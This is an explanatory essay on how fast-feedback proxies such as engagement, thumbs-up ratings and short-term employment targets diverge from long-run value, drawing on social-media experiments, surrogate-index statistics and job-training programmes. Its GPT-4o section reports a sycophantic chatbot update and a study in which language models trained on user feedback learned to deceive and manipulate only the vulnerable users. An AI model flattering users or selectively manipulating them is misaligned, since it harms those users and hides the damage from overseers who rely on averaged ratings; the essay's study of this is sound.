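A social media feed ranks posts by predicting how each person will react to them. For each candidate post, software estimates the likely viewing time and the chance of a click, a reply or a share, multiplies each estimate by a weight, and adds the results. Platforms call these reactions *engagement*. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement.

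The order of posts can depend on the weights. In this invented example, a click earns 1 point, a minute of viewing earns 0.5 points, and a reply earns either 10 or 3 points.

| Post | Chance of a click | Expected minutes | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply earns 10 | Score if a reply earns 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photos | 20% | 0.5 | 1% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Political argument | 10% | 0.3 | 5% | 0.75 | 0.40 |

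*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. A team typically tests a change on some users for one or two weeks, then uses figures such as clicks and views to decide whether to launch it. Some teams also have goals for the next six to twelve months. They measure progress by comparing other users with a *holdback*, a group of users who don't receive the new features.

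Platforms hope that people who react more will also come back more, which the industry calls *retention*, and on the whole they do. When Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed, their time on the site had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling. In a 2020 experiment, a similar change cut time by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The ordinary feeds used many signals besides predicted engagement, so these drops can't be attributed entirely to losing that one signal. People can also return to a service every day while wishing they didn't.

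### Why more engagement can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such users to a party guest who keeps eating potato chips he doesn't want. A host who judges what guests want by what they eat will refill the bowl.

In their model, a user looks at one item after another. Each item costs him W, the value of what he could be doing instead, and is worth v to him on average while he is still interested. After each item he stays interested with probability q. Once he has had enough he would like to leave, but with probability p an item tempts him to look at the next one anyway. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. The expected number of items he sees is

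E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and his expected net benefit is

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the items he wanted and the second covers the extra ones. If his net benefit would be negative, he doesn't visit. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8.

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
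| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (he stays away) | 0 |

The platform can observe how many items the user consumes but not how much he benefits. Its tests would show engagement rising steadily until he suddenly quit, and engagement would be highest when the service had become worthless to him. The platform in this model wants its users to be happy, so it would be overfitting a proxy for their happiness.

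Longer visits can also result from better content. If p stayed at zero and better content raised q to about 0.89, the user would again see nine items, but his benefit would be 9 instead of 1. Moreishness can also help the user, up to a point, if more tempting items are more valuable. If v = 2 + p, his benefit rises from 5 to about 6.5 as visits lengthen from 5 items to 6.2, then falls, reaching zero at about 14.5 items.

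The model doesn't include time, and its user already knows what his visits are worth. Real users may take months to learn this. Until they do, the harm depends on how far the feed moves, not on how many updates it takes to move that far, as with parking prices.

### Tests that gave a different answer later

More ads on a search page usually bring more clicks at first, but if the ads are poor, people gradually learn to ignore them. For example, if a company shows 10% more ads and users eventually click each ad 12% less often, it gets about 3% fewer clicks.

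*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured this learning. Google compared people who had seen a new arrangement of ads for weeks with people who saw it for only one day. Both groups saw the same ads that day, so any difference in how often they clicked came from past experience. In tests of ten changes to the ads system, users' willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level. A study usually took about three months.

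Partly because of these results, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business. But in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) report that users who saw more ads in another company's search engine experiment were more satisfied.

Other long tests have reversed an early result. Cunningham and colleagues report the first two cases in the table. Meta's analytics team described the third in a post quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023).

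| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdback after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality signals from the ranking for a random group | Views up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sends some users far fewer notifications | Use falls | Use higher after a year |

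A launch test of one or two weeks would probably have indicated the wrong direction each time, as we would expect if habits change slowly. If half of a change in habits takes two months, only about 15% of it has happened after two weeks, compared with about 65% after three months.

A short test can get the direction of an effect right and still miss most of its size. For 21 months, the music service Pandora varied how many audio ads its listeners heard. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that listening time was three times as sensitive to ads as a one-month test would have suggested.

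These cases don't tell us how often results reverse, because a surprising reversal is more likely to reach the public. They also don't show that frequent updating caused the errors. YouTube could have made the wrong decision about tabloid videos even if it had run only one test that year. But a platform that runs thousands of short tests can make the same kind of mistake many more times, and the mistakes will tend to favour whatever people like at first.

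A platform can sometimes find a better signal that is just as fast. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximizing clicks alone and started counting watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Participants in Cunningham's workshop thought reactions requiring effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking an item, were usually better predictors of retention.

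*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) supports this with data on people who had barely been using a recommendation service. About 4% of them later used it much more, and people who saved items or engaged deeply with varied content were more likely to be in that group. For several shallower signals, the correlation with later use changed sign once the researchers controlled for how much content each person had seen. These findings are correlational, and they concern how much people used the service, which may differ from how much they valued it.

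### What users say they value

Facebook's advertising shows how far the time people spend on a platform can diverge from its value to them. Since 2013, the company has shown almost no ads to a random group of users, recently 0.5% of the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 53,166 people, some in that group and some outside it, whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a sum of money. The offer was real for a few of them, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

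People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who didn't, but they valued it almost as highly. The median person with ads wanted about $31 to give up Facebook for a month, compared with $32 for the group without ads, and chance could easily explain the difference. Facebook would probably have overestimated the harm from ads if it had looked only at time spent. However, five of the seven researchers were current or former Meta employees, and the survey reached only people who still used Facebook, so it would have missed anyone the ads had driven away. In a separate experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid 82% of ads from some Facebook users, who then spent only 6% more time on the site.

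In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown first to each of 806 users, along with the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user, for every post, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

Overall, users slightly preferred the posts Twitter chose to the newest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political posts it chose less than the newest political posts, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the ones it chose expressed much more anger. Twitter's own experiments had shown that its ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political posts, the ranking that kept people there longer was not the one they said they preferred.

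Milli and colleagues then built a feed for each user from the posts the user had said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it left out posts from the other political side. Hostility toward that side stayed about the same. They chose from only about twenty posts per user, and a platform with millions might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome. Still, a feed that gives people what they ask for may not be good for politics.

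In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds for themselves. On average, their feeds resembled an engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did.

Two recent field experiments followed people for longer. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a study in which a team led by William Brady assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. The third feed limited the influence of extreme users, and after the election, people given this feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people given the engagement feed.

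The other experiment had less encouraging results. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. It tested five rankings that favoured informative or bridge-building posts. Together, these narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

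Users also reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being didn't measurably change. A ranking can therefore do some good for society without making its users happier. The extension worked only on desktop computers and didn't change the incentives of people who write posts, so Stray and colleagues expect that a platform could reduce polarization more than they did.

These experiments compared feeds designed for different goals. They support the claim that engagement is a flawed proxy, but they don't show that more frequent updates make it a worse one, because none of them varied how often a feed updated.

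### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook tried to improve its proxy by giving more weight to comments and other exchanges between people, which it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). This fits the workshop's advice because comments take more effort than clicks, but people also comment when a post makes them angry.

According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, Facebook's internal documents show only small benefits for users. In a 2018 holdback test, the new ranking raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people that year found no difference in general well-being between users who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

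In other internal work in 2020, Facebook surveyed users on whether posts were good or bad for the world. Users rated posts that reached very large audiences, especially the top 1% or 2%, worse than average. The extremal variant of Goodhart's law predicts this, though the analysis didn't isolate the effect of MSI. In 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares. In the invented example at the start of this section, that change would put the holiday photos back on top.

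Facebook took about three years to make that correction. Its feed could respond quickly to a new comment, but the rule that rewarded comments changed slowly, like the formula behind Uber's surge prices. Reviewing the weights more often might have helped, but only if someone was measuring the harm.

The six-month comparison probably also missed some effects. If publishers write angrier posts because the ranking rewards them, people in the comparison group see those posts too. Cunningham and colleagues say that many publishers report being sensitive to ranking changes in ways that experiments on individual users don't capture.

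### The GPT-4o update

Developers train chat assistants on similar signals. During reinforcement learning, they score the model's answers using several reward signals. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something is wrong with an answer, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The new signal and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

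Results from OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured flattery. OpenAI launched the new version because of the favourable trial, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The release started on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and ended the episode about five days after the release started.

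Quick feedback therefore helped both to cause the fault and to end it. A developer can learn from a thumbs-up that someone liked an answer, but not whether the answer was flattery. Once everyone had the update, OpenAI could also learn from what people were saying about the model.

OpenAI didn't update GPT-4o especially often. It had released five major updates in the year since launching the model, or about one every ten weeks, which is close to how often San Francisco adjusts its parking meter rates. The model became sycophantic because OpenAI judged answers by users' instant ratings, when a user may need much longer to find out whether the advice was good. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

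If the update had made people slightly more dependent on the assistant instead of flattering them, a weekend of monitoring would have been unlikely to catch it. OpenAI had been studying emotional reliance but hadn't yet made that work part of its launch process. Afterwards it promised to test for flattery and to block a launch over such concerns even when trials with users look good.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied more serious faults. They trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive the users who responded well to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else.

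Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real people, but the result shows why an average can be a poor safeguard. If an assistant lowers the well-being of 2% of its users by ten points and doesn't affect the rest, the average falls by only 0.2 points. The ratings might even improve, because the users being manipulated give high scores.

### Surveys and long-running comparison groups

A platform can get better information without slowing its updates. It can ask a small random sample of users whether a post was worth their time, then train software to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham's workshop were already using such surveys. When Facebook included predicted answers in its ranking of political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

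But the predictions can be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. For example, people may say they like a post but that it isn't good for the world.

A survey taken right after a video is also an early outcome. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), researchers built survey answers into the ranking of a short-video service. Satisfaction and watch time both rose in a seven-day test. The researchers describe this as "sustained user value", but seven days is much too short to show that, given how long the reversals at YouTube and Facebook took.

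Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check the proxy, but not as a target. For example, a platform could ask people how they felt about a visit and compare their answers with its length. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. The platform could also ask how much time people want to spend. The user in the earlier table wants to see five items however moreish they are, so a visit of nine would be a warning. Surveys used this way resemble the audits of New York's crime reports, and the ranking software can't overfit to answers it isn't trained on.

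Broad questions about satisfaction or well-being are closer to the goal, but Cunningham and colleagues say that ranking changes typically move the answers by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300 people in each of two groups, and detecting an effect of 0.01 takes about 157,000 in each. Few launch tests can recruit that many people willing to answer.

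Long-running holdbacks don't slow updates either, since most people still get every change. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a two-month holdback in which some people went without a filter that removes out-of-date items from a feed. People with the filter dismissed 0.16% fewer items than those without it and engaged positively 0.26% more.

A holdback can't reveal harm before the harm appears, and the company keeps updating the platform in the meantime. It also measures only the combined effect of all the changes that the comparison group didn't receive. If the company makes 500 changes in six months and the comparison group is happier, the company knows that the changes did harm overall, but not which ones to reverse.

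Small services may not have enough users to detect small changes in satisfaction. A service with a million users that keeps 1% of them as a comparison group has 10,000 people in that group, but it would need about 20,000 to reliably detect a fall in the share of satisfied users from 51% to 50%. Facebook's group without ads contained over 14 million people.

Hohnhold and colleagues at Google used their three-month studies to build a simple model that predicts the long-run effect of a change from the quality of the ads. Google could then apply the model to ordinary short tests "without slowing down development". But they had very few data points, because each study supplied only one, and they found the effects of changes to page design much harder to predict. A model like this also needs new long studies from time to time, because users and ads change.

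The choice of outcome also matters when there is a comparison group. Companies often compare how many people visit each day. In Kleinberg's example, the user keeps coming back until his benefit reaches zero. If a year of updates raised moreishness from 0 to 0.8, the number of visitors would therefore stay the same while the benefit fell by four-fifths. Asking both groups how much money they would want in return for giving up the service, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did, would be more likely to reveal the loss.

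## Can early results stand in for late ones? Employment programmes

Managers of an employment programme can get faster feedback only by measuring an early outcome, such as whether participants have a job six weeks after joining, instead of lasting gains in earnings.

Early results need more than a correlation with late ones to stand in for them. People with a job at six weeks are more likely to have one after three years, but this is partly because they were more employable to begin with. A programme that hurries people into any vacancy can raise the six-week employment rate without making anyone more employable.

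### What makes an early outcome valid

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out when early results can predict a late effect. Suppose an agency offers a new programme to some applicants at random and records early results for everyone. It also has older records showing the early and late results of other people. It can combine the two sources if

- the programme affects the late outcome only through the early outcomes that the agency measures, so that people with the same early results and background do equally well later whether or not they were in the programme (*surrogacy*), and
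- the link between early and late outcomes is the same for the new applicants as in the older records (*comparability*).

Let S be the early outcomes, X a person's background and Y the late outcome. From the older records, the agency calculates the *surrogate index*, which is the late outcome it would expect for each person:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The programme's late effect is then its average effect on the index,

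τ = E[μ(S₁, X) − μ(S₀, X)],

where S₁ and S₀ are a person's early outcomes with and without the programme. For example, suppose older records show that a job at six months adds 30 points to the chance of working five years later, and each extra $1,000 of early earnings adds 2 points. A programme that raises early employment by 10 points and early earnings by $500 should then raise employment at five years by 3 + 1 = 4 points.

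An agency with only these two sources can't test either condition, because nobody in its data has both a known programme status and a late outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore used an experiment whose late results were already known. In the 1980s, California's GAIN programme helped welfare recipients find work, and researchers followed the participants for nine years. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 in a comparison group. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's late results and tried to predict them. They used records of 13,725 people in three other counties to learn how early and late outcomes were linked.

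The programme's true effect in Riverside was to raise employment by 6.4 percentage points, averaged over the nine years.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far | Prediction of the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 8.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 4 | 11.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

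The programme's effect faded, so a manager who assumed after six quarters that the effect so far would last would have estimated nearly twice the true figure. The index's estimate at that point was close to the true figure. But after one quarter the index missed most of the effect, and a six-week measure would come even earlier.

With six quarters of data, surrogacy seemed to hold. Participants' later employment differed by only 0.4 points from that of other Riverside residents with the same early results, which could easily be chance. Comparability failed its test, because Riverside residents did slightly worse later than similar people elsewhere. That gap would cancel out if it was the same for participants and non-participants, which may be why the prediction was still good. Predicting the nine-year average was also a little easier than it sounds, because that average includes the six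 quarters used to predict it.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. When Athey and colleagues dropped the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data were consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

Other work also supports combining several early measures rather than relying on one. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reanalyses the GAIN data and finds that the index improves when it includes earnings and benefit receipt as well as employment. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a business policy tuned to revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. Index estimates closely matched the results at 18 months.

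### How a programme can raise the early outcome and still do harm

Suppose a programme raises early employment by 10 percentage points, and having an early job raises a person's chance of working three years later by 30 points. The extra early jobs should then add 3 points to later employment. But if the programme also draws people out of training courses, and this lowers later employment by 5 points, the net effect is a fall of 2 points.

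Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a programme improves an early outcome, and that early outcome improves the late one, yet the programme makes the late outcome worse. In a well-known medical example from the late 1980s, a trial found that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths.

The paradox can arise even without a side effect. Suppose an early job raises the chance of later work by 10 points for people with good qualifications and by 50 points for people without them. A programme finds early jobs for 10 qualified people who would not otherwise have had them, but its staff neglect people without qualifications, and 4 of them miss out on early jobs they would otherwise have found. Early employment rises by 6 people, but later employment falls by one (10 × 0.1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1).

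An agency could catch both problems with better records. It would need to count the people who left training in the first example and look at the two groups separately in the second. Athey and colleagues make a similar point about advertising. A misleading advert can attract clicks from people with no interest in the product, but a company that also measures time spent on its website is less likely to mistake those clicks for interest.

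### A rule that moves places every six weeks

In an invented example, programme A helps people apply for jobs at once, which raises employment by 10 points at six weeks and by 1 point at three years. Programme B trains them first, which lowers employment by 5 points at six weeks and raises it by 6 points at three years. Real programmes can also lower employment early and raise it later. *Labor Market Integration of Refugees* (2022) describes a Swedish scheme that begins with an intensive language course and supervised work practice. Job-search help typically started 11 months after researchers had assigned people to the programme, so a survey at six weeks would have found them still preparing.

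Suppose an agency enrols 1,000 people every six weeks and at first divides them equally between A and B. Whenever new six-week results arrive, software moves a tenth of all places to the programme with the higher employment rate. A has the higher rate every time, so after 30 weeks B has no places left. By the time the first three-year results arrive, the agency has enrolled 26,000 people.

| How the agency assigns places | Extra people in work at six weeks | Extra people in work at three years |
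|---|---|---|
| Moves a tenth of places every six weeks | 2,375 | 335 |
| Moves everyone to A after the first results | 2,525 | 285 |
| Keeps an even split | 650 | 910 |
| Puts everyone in B | −1,300 | 1,560 |

Compared with an even split, the software more than triples the early gain but leaves 575 fewer people in work at three years. This is proxy overfitting as defined at the start. A manager who makes a single decision after the first results moves everyone to A sooner, and so does slightly worse than the software. This counts against the relative-speed view, under which a single change should do less harm.

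The software also leaves the agency with little evidence about B. The first three-year results cover only 500 people in each programme, but reliably detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,600 in each. The agency would have to wait for results from later groups, which include fewer and fewer people in B.

### America's job-training targets

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) set up a large American programme for disadvantaged workers in 1982. Its more than 600 local training centres were judged by early outcomes, mainly participants' employment and wages when they left the programme or 13 weeks afterwards. A centre that met its targets could receive as much as 20–30% on top of its regular budget, though it couldn't pay the money to staff as bonuses.

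*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) explains that the government chose such measures because they are cheap and quickly available, while measuring a programme's real effect requires a comparison group and usually takes years. The paper also warns that training can encourage people to study further, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later.

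To see whether the targets worked, they used an experiment at 16 of the centres, in which researchers randomly admitted some applicants and turned others away for 18 months. In a fuller account, *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) divided participants into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and training centre. They checked whether the groups that scored best on the official measures also gained most from the programme over 18 and 30 months.

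They concluded that the measures had "essentially a zero correlation" with long-run gains. Of the 32 relationships they estimated, 20 were negative, including 15 of the 16 for women. In groups of women whose average hourly wage on leaving the programme was a dollar higher, its effect on earnings over 18 months was $578 lower. No measure explained more than about 12% of the differences in gains between groups. Four of six other studies they review reached similar conclusions. The one most favourable to the measures covered a programme that trained people for a single occupation, home health care, and probably led few of them into further study.

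However, most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and only a small part of the sample had 30-month results.

The targets failed partly because they counted every participant who had a job, including those who would have found work without the programme. The measures also predicted gains over 18 months poorly, and taking them 13 weeks after people left the programme usually made them worse predictors. Riverside's surrogate index, by contrast, compared participants with similar people outside the programme. The JTPA results are therefore stronger evidence against judging a programme without a comparison group than against using early outcomes in general.

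States calculated each centre's results against its targets only once a year, so a poor measure could misdirect the centres even when feedback was slow.

Heckman and colleagues give an example in which targets can do damage that the researchers' own analysis would miss. Suppose a centre serves two groups of equal size and can offer either classroom training or job-search help.

| | Long-run gain from training | Early score from training | Long-run gain from job-search help | Early score from job-search help |
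|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Group 2 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

Without targets, the centre trains the first group and gives the second group job-search help, for an average gain of 70 and an average score of 30. With targets, it gives everyone job-search help, which raises the average score to 40 but lowers the average gain to 40. A researcher who then compared the two groups would find equal scores and equal gains, so the comparison would not reveal the loss.

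The analysis would also miss any general benefit of the targets. If the targets made staff work harder and every participant gained $100 as a result, the relationship between scores and gains would stay the same.

### Did staff pick easier clients?

Critics of such targets worry most about *cream skimming*, in which staff select people who are likely to get a job quickly. The evidence from the JTPA is mixed. Heckman and colleagues cite a study of Tennessee in which 70.7% of participants found jobs, compared with an estimated 61.6% if eligible people had joined at random. But people also choose whether to apply, and many of the least educated had never heard of the programme. Staff had more influence over whether people enrolled once they had been accepted, and at that stage those who were poorer, less educated or Black were less likely to enrol.

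In Corpus Christi, Texas, staff instead favoured applicants with low expected earnings, apparently because they wanted to help those most in need, even though this made the targets harder to meet.

Picking easier clients, or cream skimming, may not have wasted much money either. If the programme left people's earnings in the same rank order, women gained about $800 over 18 months across most of the earnings range, except for roughly the bottom fifth, who earned nothing with or without the programme. Heckman and colleagues conclude that the objection to cream skimming has to rest on fairness.

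Staff may also get better at meeting targets over time, as the relative-speed view predicts. *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems*, a chapter in the same book as the 2011 analysis, says that staff learn a measure's weaknesses through daily experience and advises designers to review the rules regularly.

### An adaptive trial in Jordan

In 2019, researchers and the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, tested a rule much like the one in the example on 3,770 Syrian refugees and Jordanians looking for work (Caria, Gordon and colleagues, *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*). Each person received a small cash grant, information on how to present their skills to employers, psychological support with planning a job search, or nothing.

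An algorithm chose among these four options. It divided people into 16 groups by nationality, sex, education and work experience, and used earlier participants' results to estimate the probability p that each option was the best for a group. It then assigned the option with probability

(1 − γ) · p + γ/k,

where k is the number of options and γ is the share of places assigned purely at random. With γ at 0.2 and four options, an option that was 70% likely to be best went to 61% of new participants in the group, and even the least promising went to 5%. This minimum meant that the researchers kept learning about every option.

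The algorithm measured success by whether people had paid work after six weeks. Among Syrians, cash raised employment by only 1.3 percentage points at six weeks, which could easily have been chance. The increase was 5.2 points at two months and 3.8 points at four months. Information seemed to lower employment slightly at six weeks, but at two months it raised employment almost as much as cash did. None of the options clearly raised Jordanians' employment at any stage.

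Since the six-week results hardly differed between the four options, the algorithm mostly kept their shares near equal. It moved further from equal shares for a few groups. Among Syrian women with little education and no work experience, it was giving cash to 60% of new participants by the end. *Putting people's welfare first* (Caria 2021) reports that adapting produced almost no gain overall. In simulations that used employment at two months instead, the algorithm quickly found the better options and could have doubled the employment gains of an ordinary trial.

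Using the early outcome did little harm here, but it lost most of the benefit the algorithm could have produced. Waiting less than three weeks longer for each result would have been worthwhile, and ten months of enrolment would still have left plenty of time to adapt. The algorithm could even have used results at four months, but results at three years would have come too late.

Part of the difference may come from how the surveys were conducted rather than when. A stranger conducted the six-week survey by phone and asked very few questions, while participants already knew the later interviewers. Caria and colleagues think refugees were more willing to tell familiar interviewers about informal jobs. If so, the quick survey was a poor measure of employment even at six weeks. The trial also can't show how long the gains lasted, because the pandemic forced the researchers to cancel a survey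 planned for six months.

*Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses the data to estimate that improving the policy was worth 8.3 percentage points of employment for Syrians at two months.

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) found that AI matching software can help refugees find work. A randomized trial avoids the main weakness of the JTPA targets because it compares people's results with what would have happened without the software.

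### Waiting has a cost too

An agency that ignores early results keeps placing people in programmes that may be failing them. Caria argues that neglecting participants' welfare in this way is hard to justify as trials grow larger. Heckman and colleagues argue that feedback that takes years is little use to managers making short-term decisions, although it can help design a better system of targets.

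Suppose instead that the six-week results in the earlier example point the right way, so that A adds 6 points at three years and B adds 1. The software's rule now gets 1,485 extra people into work at three years, while an even split still gets 910. Waiting therefore means 575 fewer people in work, the same as the loss from following the rule when the early results were misleading. Because the two losses are equal, an agency should follow the early results if they are more likely to be right than wrong. The evidence from the JTPA suggests that its targets would have had difficulty meeting even that standard.

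An agency could act on early results while it waits for late ones by letting the software move places between programmes but guaranteeing each programme at least a tenth of them. The Jordan trial used a similar guarantee, with a minimum of 5%.

| | Extra people in work at three years if early results mislead | If early results are right |
|---|---|---|
| Software with no minimum | 335 | 1,485 |
| Software with a minimum of 10% | 440 | 1,380 |
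| Even split | 910 | 910 |

The minimum leads to 105 fewer jobs if the early results are right and 105 more if they are wrong. It also raises the number of people in the less favoured programme from 1,500 to 3,600, so the agency is much more likely to discover a mistake once the three-year results come in.

That helps only if someone collects those results. In the misleading case, an agency that never looks beyond six weeks will keep choosing A, and for every 1,000 people it enrols, 50 fewer will have a job at three years than if it had chosen B. Over a decade, those losses add up to far more than the loss from waiting three years to find out.

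Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a public library of early outcomes that have correctly predicted late ones in several studies. If six quarters of data turned out to be enough for most job-training programmes, an agency could judge a new one after 18 months instead of nine years. Like Google's model of the long-run effects of ads, the library would still need new long-term studies from time to time.
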